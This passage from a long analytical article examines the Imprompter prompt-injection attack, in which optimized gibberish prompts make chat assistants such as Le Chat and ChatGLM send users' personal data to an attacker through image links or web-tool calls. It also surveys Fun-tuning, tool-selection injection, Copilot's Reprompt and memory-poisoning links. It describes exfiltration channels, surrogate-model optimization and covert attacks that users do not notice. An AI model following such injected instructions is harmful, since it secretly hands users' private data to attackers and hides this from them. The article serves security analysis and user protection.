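| Recall | 47.0% | 41.2% | 51.0% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o recognizes context | 75.2% | 88.0% | 46.8% | 36.0% |

With the optimized prompt, the average link from Le Chat contained about 3.0 of 7.4 personal items (41.2%). At a precision of 70.4%, the average link had roughly 4.3 terms, of which 1.3 were not personal data. One of these belonged there because the target included the subject of the conversation, so Le Chat may have made fewer mistakes than the precision suggests. Its main shortcoming was leaving out more than half of the personal data.

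The perfect score for valid links comes from only 25 attempts. If the true rate were 86%, the probability of 25 successes in a row would be

$$0.86^{25} \approx 0.023$$

or about one in 43. A 95% confidence interval therefore reaches down to about 86%. The choice of prompt may also have flattered the result. From each search's final pool, the researchers picked the prompt that did best on Mistral Nemo in the test conversations, and they then used the same conversations on Le Chat.

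GPT-4o's context scores deserve less weight than the scores in the other rows, because GPT-4o only had to say whether the link gave any information about the user's request, intentions or affairs. One of the context scores is also impossible under the researchers' definition. A reply without a valid link counts as a no, so the context score can't be higher than the share of valid links. For the plain English prompt on Mistral Nemo, however, the context score is 46.8% and the share of valid links is 40.0%. Either one of these numbers is wrong, or GPT-4o also judged replies that had no valid link. If the 40.0% is wrong, the comparison with plain English on Mistral Nemo is affected too. The Le Chat figures don't have this problem.

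### Where the 80% comes from

In their abstract, Fu and colleagues claim a "nearly 80% success rate" for the personal data attack on Le Chat. In their list of contributions, they specify a correct image link every time and 80% precision. Their test on Le Chat did produce a correct link every time, but precision was 70.4%.

The 80% in the abstract is probably the 79.8% from Mistral Nemo, which ran on the group's own hardware. That test used neither Mistral's website nor the model behind it, so it can't be the "end-to-end evaluation" the abstract mentions. The only precision near 80% in the personal data test on Le Chat is the plain English prompt's 80.2%, and the abstract isn't about that prompt.

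An early draft, which Fu and colleagues wrote before ChatGLM's developers had answered them, already contained the mismatch, with the same claim in the abstract and the same Le Chat figures in the results.

The number's meaning also changed as others repeated it. Black Hat MEA's *An AI prompt that extracts personal data from chatbots*, an article from the organizers of a security conference, gives the attack on Le Chat "an 80% success rate". Every attempt in the personal data test produced a link, but most readers would take this phrase to mean that one attempt in five failed. Someone who took it to mean that the attacker gets 80% of the victim's personal data would be wrong by a factor of about two.

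### What the search added to plain English

Precision and recall leave out every conversation in which the model failed to write a valid link. This favours the plain English prompt, which failed in 14 of 25 conversations on Le Chat. To find out how much an attacker gets per attempt, one has to multiply the recall by the share of valid links:

$$\text{optimized: } 1.00 \times 0.412 = 0.412$$

$$\text{plain English: } 0.440 \times 0.482 \approx 0.212$$

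The optimized prompt leaked about 41% of the personal data per attempt and the plain English prompt about 21%. With 7.4 items per conversation, this is roughly 3.0 items against 1.6. (The estimate assumes that the 11 conversations in which plain English worked contained about as many items as the others.)

The optimized prompt's whole advantage over the plain English prompt comes from producing more links. When the plain English prompt did produce a link, the link contained more personal data, about 3.6 items compared with 3.0 for the optimized prompt, and personal data made up a larger share of its terms.

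This doesn't prove that plain English is better at extraction. The 11 conversations may have been the easy ones, with a name and address at the top of a letter, and the optimized prompt might have done just as well on those. For the keyword test, the researchers warn against comparing the precision of prompts that produce very different numbers of valid links. There is also no sign that the search improved extraction. On Mistral Nemo, the prompt from the first of two search runs did much worse than plain English, with a precision of 54.3% and a recall of 30.1%. The second run raised these to 79.8% and 47.0%, still a little below plain English.

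The gain in reliability is too large to be luck, even with only 25 conversations. The optimized prompt worked and the plain English prompt failed in 14 of them, and the reverse never happened. If the prompts were equally reliable, the chance of all 14 going the same way would be 1 in 8,192.

However, the researchers compared the optimized prompt with only one hand-written prompt, and small changes to that prompt had a large effect. The search for the personal data prompt started from practically the same English text, with a few stray exclamation marks and two spelling mistakes. On Mistral Nemo, this version produced valid links in 77.2% of trials before the search changed any tokens, compared with 40.0% for the clean version. A patient attacker could probably have found a readable prompt that worked on Le Chat more often than 44.0% of the time. The gap between 44% and 100% therefore shows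 how much better the optimized prompt was than this particular instruction, but not how much of the improvement required gradients.

In the keyword test, there was hardly any gap to begin with. Le Chat's quota kept the group from trying a plain English keyword prompt on the product, but they did try one on Mistral Nemo:

| Keyword prompts on Mistral Nemo | Valid links | Precision | GPT-4o recognizes a keyword |
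|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 86% | 86.1% | 38.3% |
| Optimized, used on Le Chat | 90.0% | 87.2% | 83.7% |
| Optimized, second version | 89.7% | 86.0% | 76.7% |

Optimizing each prompt took about a day of computing, raised the share of valid links by four percentage points and did not change the precision. Stray punctuation did not help this time. The two starting texts produced valid links in 73.0% and 64.3% of trials, so the search first had to make up for the drop the punctuation had caused.

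The last column is the only hint in the Mistral tests that a search can improve extraction. Nearly all the words that the model sent out under the plain English prompt came from the conversation, but GPT-4o seldom recognized a keyword among them. Perhaps the model often picked unimportant words, and the search found a prompt that made it pick better ones. Or GPT-4o may have been inconsistent, as the researchers found it to be in general. The difference of about 40 points is large for noise, but it's hard to tell without seeing the links.

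Willison considers the disguise to be the new part of the paper. The keyword results fit this view well, because an English sentence was almost as reliable as the optimized prompts, and the main benefit of the search was to make the prompt unreadable to people. For personal data, the search also more than doubled the number of successful attempts. Attackers usually have to give up something to disguise a prompt, but here they lost at most a few percentage points of recall.

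### Failed attempts

Le Chat failed to write a valid link in 15 of the 98 keyword conversations. Fu and colleagues found that in most of the failures on Le Chat and ChatGLM, the assistant had picked out keywords but listed them as ordinary text, without a link. The extra term in the loss, which rewards a correct opening of the link, targets this kind of error but evidently didn't eliminate it.

Occasionally, the assistant wrote the correct link inside a code block. Chat interfaces display code blocks exactly as written, so the browser doesn't load an image. In rare cases, the reply had nothing to do with the task.

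A failed attempt is more likely to give the attack away than a successful one. When the attack works, Alice sees an empty reply and may assume that the prompt is useless. A failed attempt can show her a list of words from her own conversation, which is odd but harmless, or a code block containing a strange web address with her details in it.

The researchers define a reply as correct if the link appears anywhere in it, which would include links in code blocks. Yet they list replies with the link in a code block among the failures. If the software counted some of them as successes, the true rate is slightly lower than 84.7%. Such replies were uncommon, so the error can't be large.

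### Conversations without personal data

The researchers also ran the personal data prompt on Le Chat with the 98 ShareGPT conversations from the keyword test, which they treated as free of personal data. Le Chat still wrote a valid link in 89 of them, or 90.8%.

Only 41.8% of the words in these links came from the conversation, and GPT-4o recognized a keyword in 35 of the 98 cases. The prompt therefore made Le Chat produce a link even when there was nothing to steal, and Le Chat made up words to fill it. An attacker who spread such a prompt widely would receive many useless requests along with the valuable ones, though even a useless request would reveal the user's IP address.

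The prompt succeeded on all 25 applications, but this run covered almost four times as many conversations, and the same prompt failed in about one of eleven. If it failed just as often in conversations about applications, it would still get through 25 of them without a failure about 9% of the time. The applications may have been easier, since they contained the kind of data that the group had optimized the prompt to find. Even so, it is safer to say that the prompt works on Le Chat about nine times in ten or better than to say that it always works.

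### Other evidence on Le Chat

All these figures come from the team that invented the attack. Promptfoo, a company that makes testing software for AI applications, lists Le Chat among the affected systems in its vulnerability database entry *Agent Tool Misuse Attacks*. The entry relies on the paper alone, and Promptfoo notes that nobody has independently verified the findings.

Researchers can no longer repeat the Le Chat test in its original form because Mistral stopped loading external images on 13 September 2024, four days after the group first reported the problem. The tests on Mistral Nemo are easier to check because the model is open-weight and the group has published its code.

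0DIN's *Mistral LeChat Data Exfiltration via Email Embedded Indirect Prompt Injection* shows another way to get data out of Le Chat, one that doesn't require the victim to paste anything into the chat. The attacker sends the victim an email with hidden commands, which Le Chat follows when it uses its email functions. Le Chat then sends the conversation, encoded in Base64, to an address the attacker controls, and the attacker also learns the victim's IP address and browser type. 0DIN, which sells reports on such vulnerabilities, keeps the full prompts for its customers.

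## ChatGLM, Llama and closed models: how far the attack reaches

Le Chat suited the attack because Mistral had published a model apparently close to the one in the product. ChatGLM, the other assistant that met Fu and colleagues' criteria, suited it less well. The group optimized prompts on the open-weight GLM-4-9B as a surrogate, and some of them behaved quite differently on ChatGLM's website.

### Personal data on ChatGLM

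Fu and colleagues optimized two personal data prompts on GLM-4, labelled A and B below. They tested both on ChatGLM, along with the plain English instruction they had used on Le Chat, in the same 25 conversations. The last column gives the share of the personal data that leaks per attempt, calculated as for Le Chat.

| | Valid links | Precision | Recall | Leaked per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
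| Prompt A, GLM-4 | 92.0% | 48.1% | 22.0% | 20% |
| Prompt B, GLM-4 | 90.1% | 39.3% | 16.8% | 15% |
| Plain English, GLM-4 | 52% | 71.7% | 61.0% | 32% |
| Prompt A, ChatGLM | 96.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt B, ChatGLM | 92.0% | 34.7% | 63.0% | 58% |
| Plain English, ChatGLM | 40.0% | 89.1% | 48.1% | 19% |

Prompt A produced a valid link in 24 of 25 conversations on ChatGLM, but each link contained only one term, which ChatGLM had copied from the prompt. An attacker would have learned only the users' IP addresses. Prompt B had a recall of 63.0% on the ChatGLM product, compared with 16.8% on GLM-4.

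The surrogate had therefore ranked the two prompts in the wrong order. An attacker who sent out the prompt that did better on the surrogate, without trying it on ChatGLM, would have stolen no personal data. This protects users only a little, because an attacker can open an account and find the working prompt in a few tries.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the model behind ChatGLM is much larger than GLM-4-9B and substantially different. A larger model may be better at finding personal data, which would fit the result for prompt B. However, the plain English prompt's recall fell from 61.0% on GLM-4 to 48.1% on the product, and a more capable model should have raised it. The 48.1% comes from only ten conversations, so the drop may be chance. Products also usually add the vendor's instructions to a conversation, which could have changed the outcome. The group had no way to tell which of these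 explanations was correct.

Prompt B also made ChatGLM send a lot of other text. With 7.4 personal items per conversation, a recall of 63.0% is about 4.7 items per link. At a precision of 34.7%, the average link must have had around 13 terms, eight or nine of which weren't personal data, compared with about four terms in total for Le Chat's links. Prompt B's high recall may come partly from ChatGLM copying so much of the conversation into the address.

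On GLM-4, the plain English prompt leaked more personal data per attempt than either optimized prompt. Optimization raised the share of valid links from about half to nine in ten, but those links contained too little personal data to make up the difference. On ChatGLM, prompt B leaked three times as much as the plain English prompt.

The abstract claims that the attacks "reliably work" on ChatGLM. They did reliably produce links, but only one of the two prompts leaked any personal data. GPT-4o also gave an impossible score, as it did in the Mistral Nemo test. It found useful context in 100% of cases for the plain English prompt, although only 40% of the replies had a valid link. Perhaps GPT-4o judged only the ten replies with a link.

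### Keywords, with and without an image

The search improved the keyword prompts for GLM-4 more than any others in the paper. These prompts also show that the attack doesn't need an image. Many assistants can open web pages, and a page's address can carry data just as well as an image's.

GLM-4 calls its browser tool by writing a short line that resembles Python code. Such a tool usually runs on the vendor's servers, so the attacker's log would show the vendor's IP address instead of the user's. The attacker would still get the words in the URL, even if the chat window never loaded an image.

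The table compares plain English prompts with optimized ones. The group ran all the tests on its own hardware. Where the table gives two figures, the group published two optimized prompts for the same target. In one browser test, the model had to write the keywords as a path, and in the other as a search query.

| Model and route | Valid, plain English | Valid, optimized | Precision, plain English | Precision, optimized |
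|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4, image link | 0% | 89.6%, 84.0% | none | 77.1%, 85.6% |
| GLM-4, browser, query | 32.3% | 92.4% | 6.0% | 85.6% |
| GLM-4, browser, path | 63.6% | 87.0% | 48.3% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, browser | 72.3% | 79.0%, 81.6% | 92% | 90.0%, 89.4% |

GLM-4 never wrote a valid image link with the plain English keyword prompt. The rough English starting texts for the two searches also scored 0%. The searches could still make progress because the loss measures the probability of the correct link, which can rise a lot before the model first writes one.

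GLM-4 can follow such an instruction in plain English, since it wrote valid links in 52% of trials when the plain English prompt asked for personal data. The 0% for the keyword prompt is more likely due to that prompt's wording, and the group tried only one wording for each target.

The better of the two image prompts also worked on the ChatGLM website, where it produced a valid link in 97 of 98 conversations. Precision fell from 77.1% to 62.5%, and GPT-4o found a keyword in 58 conversations, so about two in five links contained none that it detected. Le Chat showed a similar drop in precision. In both products, moving from the surrogate reduced the accuracy of the links' contents more than the rate of valid links. ChatGLM's daily conversation limit prevented a test of the plain English keyword prompt, so it's unclear how much the search contributed to the results there.

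In the browser tests, the search also improved what the model put into the address. With the plain English query prompt, GLM-4 made a valid call in about a third of trials, but hardly any of the words in the address came from the conversation, and GPT-4o never recognized a keyword. After the search, 85.6% of the words came from the conversation and GPT-4o recognized a keyword in 91.5% of cases. The different shares of valid calls cannot explain such a wide gap in precision. These results are much stronger evidence that a search can improve extraction than the Mistral tests, which only hinted at it. The group did not try the browser prompts on the ChatGLM website.

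The researchers had to build their own assistant to test the attack on Llama 3.1 70B. Meta's assistant, meta.ai, ran on a Llama model, but its software removed any web address the model generated, and it had no tool for opening arbitrary pages. The researchers used a framework that Meta provides to connect Llama to a tool that could open any address. They optimized the prompts on the same model they attacked, so the Llama results don't test whether prompts optimized on one model work on another.

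On Llama, the search added only seven to nine percentage points to the share of valid calls and did not improve precision. Both optimized prompts still contain legible English words that request just two nouns, so each call probably contained very little information. As with the keyword prompts for Mistral Nemo, the main benefit to an attacker was the disguise. The optimized Llama prompts have perplexities of 23,323 and 56,927, compared with 616 for the plain English one.

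How much the search helps depends on both the model and the task. On GLM-4, it turned a useless instruction into one that worked nine times in ten for image links with keywords, but it made the attack less effective for personal data.

### When no similar open model exists

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models secret. Fu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that prompts optimized on open-weight models might not transfer to a closed model without a similar open-weight counterpart. An attacker could instead try to optimize a prompt by querying the closed model directly, but they expected this to be extremely difficult without gradients. Others had made such searches work for jailbreaks, where the target is simpler.

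Later work shows that text optimized on one company's model can affect another company's model, at least when the target is easy. In *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) attacked assistants that choose from a large collection of tools. For each request, a search component finds a few tools with suitable descriptions, and the language model picks one. The attacker publishes a tool and optimizes its description so that the model will pick it.

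Shi and colleagues used gradients from Meta's Llama 3 8B to optimize some of these descriptions. GPT-4o then picked the attacker's tool in 91.9% of trials on one benchmark and 84.4% on another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked it in 92.9% and 88.0% of trials on the same benchmarks.

These are high rates for transfer between unrelated models. But the model had to pick some tool anyway, and the attacker only needed it to write the same tool name every time, without copying anything from the user's conversation. The results also don't show that gradients are necessary. In a second version of the attack, a language model rewrote the description and tested its variants on Llama 3.3 70B. This version did better in six of eight comparisons on closed models, although the larger surrogate model may have helped.

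### Fun-tuning: a search guided by the vendor's own service

In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) found a way to search for attack prompts directly on a closed model. Two of the five researchers, Xiaohan Fu and Earlence Fernandes, had also worked on *Imprompter*.

Several vendors let customers fine-tune a closed model, that is, train it further on their own examples. During training, the service reports the loss on these examples, which developers need to judge whether the training is working. An attacker searching for a prompt needs almost the same number.

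Labunets and colleagues submitted candidate prompts to Google's fine-tuning service for Gemini as training examples, with the output they wanted as the correct answer. They trained the model so little that it hardly changed, so the loss reported by the service roughly measured how well each candidate worked on the original model.

This search has no gradient, so in the five-token example the attacker would have the column of true losses but not the scores that produce the shortlist, and would have to draw candidates at random. The reported losses were also noisy, so the candidate with the lowest reported loss was usually among the best few but not always the best.

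The group tested the method on 40 hand-written injections from Purple Llama, a set of security tests published by Meta. In a typical case, the user asks Gemini what a piece of code does, and a comment in the code contains an order to give a false answer. The researchers left the order in plain English and searched for a short string of tokens to put before and after it, so only part of the finished prompt was unreadable.

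GPT-4o judged the replies and counted an attack as failed if Gemini mentioned the injected instruction to the user, even if Gemini also gave the false answer. As a control, the researchers repeated the search with random numbers in place of the reported losses.

| Success rate | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| Search with random numbers | 43.8% | 61.3% |
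| Fun-tuning | 65.3% | 82.0% |

Even the control did much better than the original injections. For each injection, the group counted the best result from all rounds of the search, which favors any method that gets many tries. The control had as many tries as the real search, so it is the fairer comparison. The real search, which used the reported losses, scored about 21 percentage points higher than the control on both models.

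The attack worked least often when the injected instruction was to send the user to a fake password-reset page. It succeeded about 10% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 20% on 1.0 Pro. The researchers think Google had trained the models to resist phishing.

Prompts from the search on Gemini 1.5 Flash also worked on the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, succeeding 89.0% of the time. But the control prompts reached 85.5%, a difference within the margin of error. Labunets and colleagues suggest that the newer model may simply be better at following instructions, including injected ones.

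One search took about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash, mostly because each request to the fine-tuning service was slow. Google offered fine-tuning for free at the time, and all the attacks together cost less than $10.

Fun-tuning removes the need for a surrogate, but it doesn't show that an attacker can steal personal data from a closed model in this way. Labunets and colleagues ran a separate search for each injection, with a fixed output as the target, whereas Fu and colleagues' target changed with every conversation. Labunets and colleagues also explicitly excluded attacks that make the model reveal the rest of its input.

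According to Labunets and colleagues, Google had tried something closer to this on Gemini 1.5. Its researchers used internal access and 15 million queries to search for general-purpose strings that would make the model disclose sensitive information, and the strings succeeded in 0 to 9% of cases. The search used a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidates, so a better method might have succeeded more often. Still, the result supports Fu and colleagues' expectation that their kind of target would be very hard to reach without gradients.

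Labunets and colleagues told Google about the attack on 18 November 2024. In early April 2025, Google restricted the settings of its fine-tuning service so that customers could no longer make the training negligible or match the reported losses to individual examples. The researchers had doubted that vendors would restrict these settings much, because they are also useful to honest developers. OpenAI introduced a similar limit around January 2025, while the group was testing the attack on GPT-4 models. The group had not reported the attack to OpenAI and doesn't know why it made the change. When Android Authority covered the attack, Google did not comment on it directly but said in general terms that defending against such attacks was "an ongoing priority".

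### Leaks from newer assistants

A limited literature search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that repeats the *Imprompter* experiment on a current assistant, using gradient-optimized prompts that have to find different personal data in each conversation. Other studies have produced similar leaks with other methods.

The closest test on a closed model is in Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which tried automatically generated attack texts on invented conversations with Gemini. In one scenario, the text reached Gemini in content that it had retrieved for the user, and was meant to make Gemini find a passport number in the conversation and send it out through another tool call. The text couldn't name the number because each conversation contained a different one. Gemini 2.0 without added defences often sent the number. In the published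 example, Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained on attacks of this kind, warned the user about the danger.

An attacker may not need an automatic search. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) tested plain-language injections on assistants that handled tasks for customers of a simulated bank. The models frequently refused to give out passwords, but they often disclosed other personal data, even when the attacker requested both in the same injection. One reply contained a warning that sharing the password would be a security risk, followed by the account balance and the customer's city.

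*An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) demonstrated a leak from ChatGPT in a February 2026 test. Hidden instructions in web content made ChatGPT call its web tool with an address that contained a fictitious user's date of birth, and the date appeared in the attacker's server log. The test was only qualitative, so it shows that the leak was possible but not how often it would succeed. Fu and colleagues had tried the same web-tool route on GLM-4 and Llama.

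## Users who paste prompts they found online

In the tests on Le Chat and ChatGLM, a script entered the attacker's prompt into the chat. In a real attack, a user has to enter it. Fu and colleagues describe how this might happen to Alice, the job applicant in their example.

Alice wants help with a cover letter. She looks for a prompt on a site such as PromptBase or ShareGPT, where people offer prompts or share their chats. The prompt she finds is unreadable, but she pastes it into Le Chat along with her letter. The reply is empty, but her browser has already sent her name and contact details to the attacker. Alice concludes that the prompt doesn't work and tries others.

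For this to happen, five things must be true:

1. Alice finds the prompt.
2. She trusts the claim attached to it, for instance that it polishes cover letters.
3. She runs text that she can't read.
4. The chat contains her personal data.
5. She doesn't notice the request to the attacker's server.

Researchers have measured how often real users put personal data into chats. The other points on the list are supported by argument, not measurements, because Fu and colleagues tested models and products rather than people. The success rates they report show how often the attack works once the prompt and the data are both in the chat.

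### Why someone might run gibberish

Fu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could post the prompt on a sharing site under a false description, or spread it on social media with a claim that it does something amazing to ChatGPT. They also mention web pages and emails that an assistant reads for its user, a route used in several of the 2023 attacks, where the attacker doesn't need to persuade anyone to paste a prompt.

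Posting a prompt takes almost no effort, so the attack could be worthwhile even if only one reader in a thousand used the prompt. The actual rate is unknown. A limited search found no study of how people choose shared prompts or whether they read them before using them.

Gibberish may not help the attacker at this stage. Many people probably don't read a long prompt before they paste it, and Samoilenko's copy-and-paste attack depended on this. An attacker could hide one sentence about an image link in a page of sensible advice on cover letters. That page would look normal to someone skimming it, while the gibberish in an optimized prompt might put them off pasting it.

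The disguise matters more with users who read a prompt before pasting it. Willison explains that people are easier to trick into pasting a prompt if they can't tell that it is meant to steal their data. If the malicious instruction is an English sentence buried in a prompt on a sharing site, one careful reader can warn everyone else. In the optimized prompt, the same reader would find little to warn about. The attacker's server name does appear in it, but Fu and colleagues deliberately chose a name that doesn't look like a web address.

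Gibberish itself can still arouse suspicion. Fu and colleagues argue that people had already begun to share optimized prompts for harmless purposes, and that malicious prompts could spread among these as malware does among apps. If users expect a well-tuned prompt to look strange, a strange prompt won't put them off. The paper gives no figures for this trend. It cites earlier work in which harmless, automatically tuned prompts also had high perplexity, which shows that harmless gibberish exists but not how many people had come across it. It seems unlikely that many job applicants had by 2024.

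The claim that unreadable prompts fool more users than readable ones is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by showing two groups of people the same description of a prompt, giving one group a plain English version and the other an unreadable one, and counting how many in each group run it.

### What people tell a chatbot

There is better evidence on what an attacker would find in the chat. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) studied about 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, the collection from which Fu and colleagues later took the job and visa applications they used. They included only one conversation per IP address so that a few heavy users wouldn't dominate the sample. A commercial Microsoft tool that detects personal data flagged something in over 70% of the queries.

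This doesn't mean that an attacker could identify 70% of users. Most of the items the tool found were names of people and organizations, while email and home addresses were among the rarest. WildChat users often ask for stories, and the tool can't distinguish a character's name from that of the user's neighbour. It also mislabelled pieces of program code as web addresses.

Other errors had the opposite effect. The original chats contained more personal data than the published ones, because WildChat's curators had already removed some. None of the strings that the tool labelled as international bank account numbers were correctly labelled, but most were access codes for online services, which a thief could also use. Mireshghallah and colleagues excluded passport numbers from their count because the tool made too many mistakes with them, though one of the numbers it flagged was real.

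Personal data also turned up in tasks where users may not realize they are sharing any. The tool flagged 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. The translation figure makes sense because anyone who wants an email translated is likely to paste in the names of the sender and recipient too.

Conversations like Alice's are much rarer. They make up about 1% of the sample if Fu and colleagues took their 49 applications from the roughly 5,000 conversations for which Mireshghallah's group had published labels. But an attacker can target people like her by falsely describing the prompt as a way to polish cover letters, which attracts users who are about to paste one in.

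Almost 15% of the queries touched on a sensitive subject that such a tool isn't designed to detect, such as sexual preferences or drug use. For these users, the keyword prompts may be a greater threat than the personal data prompts, because a few keywords can reveal what someone asked about.

The sample has its own bias. WildChat offered free access to OpenAI's models to people who agreed to share their chats. Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect that some of them used it to keep risky requests away from their own OpenAI accounts, which would make sensitive subjects look more common than they are. On the other hand, users who knew others would read their chats may have held back. The kinds of personal data in WildChat and ShareGPT were similar overall.

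A chatbot can also draw out more than a user meant to say. King's College London reports a study in which chatbots built to extract personal information got users to reveal up to 12.5 times more of it. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues gave Bing Chat a similar task, and it got a user's name through conversation. By contrast, Fu and colleagues' prompts take only what is already in the conversation.

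The order of events matters for the same reason. In the tests, the personal data was in earlier messages and the prompt came last. If Alice pasted the prompt into an empty chat and added her letter afterwards, the first image request would contain nothing from the letter. The paper doesn't test whether the prompt would act again on the next reply.

### What Alice can tell from the reply

Researchers usually count a prompt injection as successful if the assistant does what the attacker wanted. *What Did You Do Behind My Back?!*, a 2026 paper for the machine learning conference ICML, divides these successes by what the user can learn from the final reply. Suppose a user asks a banking assistant about last month's spending, and an instruction hidden in the transaction list makes it change the user's password. If the reply mentions the new password, *What Did You Do Behind My Back?!* calls the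 success overt. If the reply covers only the spending, the success is covert. Every success is one or the other, so

$$\text{attack success rate} = \text{covert success rate} + \text{overt success rate}$$

where each rate is a share of all attempts. If 40 of 100 attempts succeed and 25 of those 40 replies don't mention the attack, the covert rate is 25% and the overt rate is 15%.

*Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) examined 2,087 successful attacks on assistants with tools to find out why some were overt, meaning the assistant's final reply revealed them, and others were covert. The final reply tends to describe the last thing the assistant did. In 71% of the overt cases, the assistant stopped after the attacker's task and reported it. In 68% of the covert cases, it returned to the user's task before replying, and the reply was about that task.

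These attacks arrived in material that the assistant fetched with its tools, whereas Alice pasted hers. The theft from her is still covert by this definition, because an empty reply doesn't mention an attack. But the definition depends only on whether the reply discloses the attack. Alice notices that something went wrong because she didn't get the better letter she asked for, and she blames the quality of the prompt.

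The classification of Alice's case also depends on which version of the reply the judge reads. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the replies, and one sign of an overt success was a web address that belonged to the attacker. The raw text that Le Chat's model writes for Alice is little more than such an address, so a judge that read it would call the attack overt, although Alice never sees the address. The judge should get the reply as it appears on the screen, because the point is what a user can notice.

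*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, which draws on a large public competition, calls concealment an underexplored part of the threat, because users tend to see only the final response. The attack on Alice is less well concealed than some older ones, such as Samoilenko's attack and the altered pictures of 2023, where the user could still get a normal answer. Finding a text prompt that also produced a polished letter would probably have been harder, because the target output would have been much longer.

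### Links that come with a prompt

Cluley wrote in *AI chatbots can be tricked by hackers into stealing your data* (October 2024) that there was no evidence of anyone using the technique to steal personal information. However, such thefts could go unnoticed. A victim like Alice could report only that the prompt didn't work, because the stolen data would be in the attacker's server log. A vendor could search its stored chats for suspicious image links, but only if it knew to look for them.

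Attackers can exploit trust in ready-made prompts more easily with a link, because the user no longer has to find, copy or paste anything. Many assistants accept a prompt as part of a web address. Clicking such a link opens a chat with the prompt already in the input box, and some assistants run it at once.

*Reprompt* (2026), by the data security company Varonis, demonstrates this kind of theft on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for consumers. Varonis put an instruction into a genuine Copilot link. When the victim clicked the link, Copilot ran the instruction in the victim's session and opened an address on Varonis' test server, with personal data inserted into the address. Copilot had a safeguard that removed sensitive data from such addresses, but it applied only to the first request, so a repeated request got through.

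The server's response contained a further instruction, which led to another request and response. Successive instructions requested more information, including the user's location and a summary of the last conversation. According to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026), the researchers obtained the target's name, location and details of events from the chat history. The attack continued even after the user closed the chat.

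The Reprompt attack on Microsoft Copilot works without two of the conditions in Alice's story. The attacker doesn't have to persuade the victim to copy and paste instructions, as eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration* points out. The victim also doesn't need to have typed any personal data into the current chat, because Copilot could draw on what it remembered from earlier ones. Even a victim who read the instruction in the link could not have seen everything the attacker wanted, because the server sent most of the questions later.

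Varonis researchers carried out the Reprompt attack, so it is evidence of a vulnerability, not of a crime. According to BeyondMachines, Microsoft received the report on 31 August 2025 and fixed the vulnerability on 13 January 2026. Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses. In June 2026, however, Varonis announced SearchLeak, a similar attack on Copilot Enterprise Search that also starts from a prompt in a link. SearchLeak is more dangerous for companies because the assistant can read whatever its user can read at work.

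There is also evidence of real abuse, though with a different aim. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt that asks it to summarize the page, but also to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. If the assistant stores this in its memory, it may favour the company in later conversations about health, money or software.

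Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind over 60 days, in links that appeared in email traffic. They came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health services, finance and one security vendor. All of the companies were real businesses rather than criminal groups. Free tools for making the links help explain how quickly the practice spread. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to get into an assistant's memory.

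These findings are the best evidence so far that people outside research exploit users' trust in ready-made prompts. The companies wanted publicity, so the findings are not evidence of data theft. Microsoft counted prompts and companies but doesn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants followed the prompts. It adds that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases Copilot no longer behaved as earlier reports had described.

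Microsoft's published examples are in plain English. The companies didn't need gibberish, because they put the prompt in the address behind a button, which few people inspect. This supports the objection that an attacker can often succeed without an optimized prompt.

Microsoft also lists pasted prompts as a way to plant false memories, but the trend it observed relied on links. Attackers can also hide instructions in web pages, which doesn't require the user to trust a prompt. There are known cases of this, as the full title of Gurucul's *Fooling AI Agents* (2026) indicates by describing web-based injection "observed in the wild".

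Shared skills for AI agents raise the same problem as shared prompts. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that a user adds to an agent so it can handle a certain kind of task. A user who installs a stranger's skill relies on its description, as Alice did with the prompt. A malicious instruction in a skill could do more harm than one in a pasted prompt, because the agent may follow it every time it uses the skill.

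### Advice to users

Cluley advises telling chatbots less about yourself and avoiding prompts from untrusted sources, especially if you don't understand what they do. An assistant doesn't need Alice's real name, address or phone number to improve her letter. She could write placeholders and fill in the details afterwards. The same prompt would then send the attacker her IP address and perhaps the job she wants, but no contact details.

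Placeholders don't help when the question depends on the data, as with some visa forms. People are also bad at spotting the private details that their own writing reveals. Kanary's *We Doxxed Our Own Teammate Using ChatGPT* describes a 2026 study in which 240 people did only slightly better than chance at this. When they rewrote the text, their changes solved the problem about 28% of the time. ChatGPT did better, but using it means giving it the original text. Paraphrasing was the most popular fix and the least effective, while vaguer wording worked better. These figures come from a second-hand account on a company's website, so they deserve some caution.

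Microsoft also tells users not to paste prompts from untrusted sources, and to read prompts carefully for words such as "remember", "always" and "from now on". This can catch an English instruction that alters an assistant's memory, but it is useless against an optimized prompt, which needn't contain any of these words. Users can follow Microsoft's advice to delete false memories later, but they can't get back data that has reached an attacker's server.

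Varonis advises users to open links only from trusted sources and to read any prompt that appears automatically before running it. Reading the prompt first would not have helped in Varonis's own demonstration, because Copilot ran it as soon as the page loaded. Microsoft suggests hovering over a link to see where it leads, but in both companies' examples the link leads to a real assistant's website, and the only warning sign is the text after the site's name in the address.

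Fu and colleagues believe that the only way to find out what an unreadable prompt does is to try it. But trying it gives away Alice's data. She could test it more safely with an invented letter in a new chat, with the assistant's memory turned off. The prompt would then reveal little more than her IP address. But she would have to suspect the prompt before taking these precautions, and if she suspected it, she could choose not to run it.

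## Whether a filter can catch unreadable prompts

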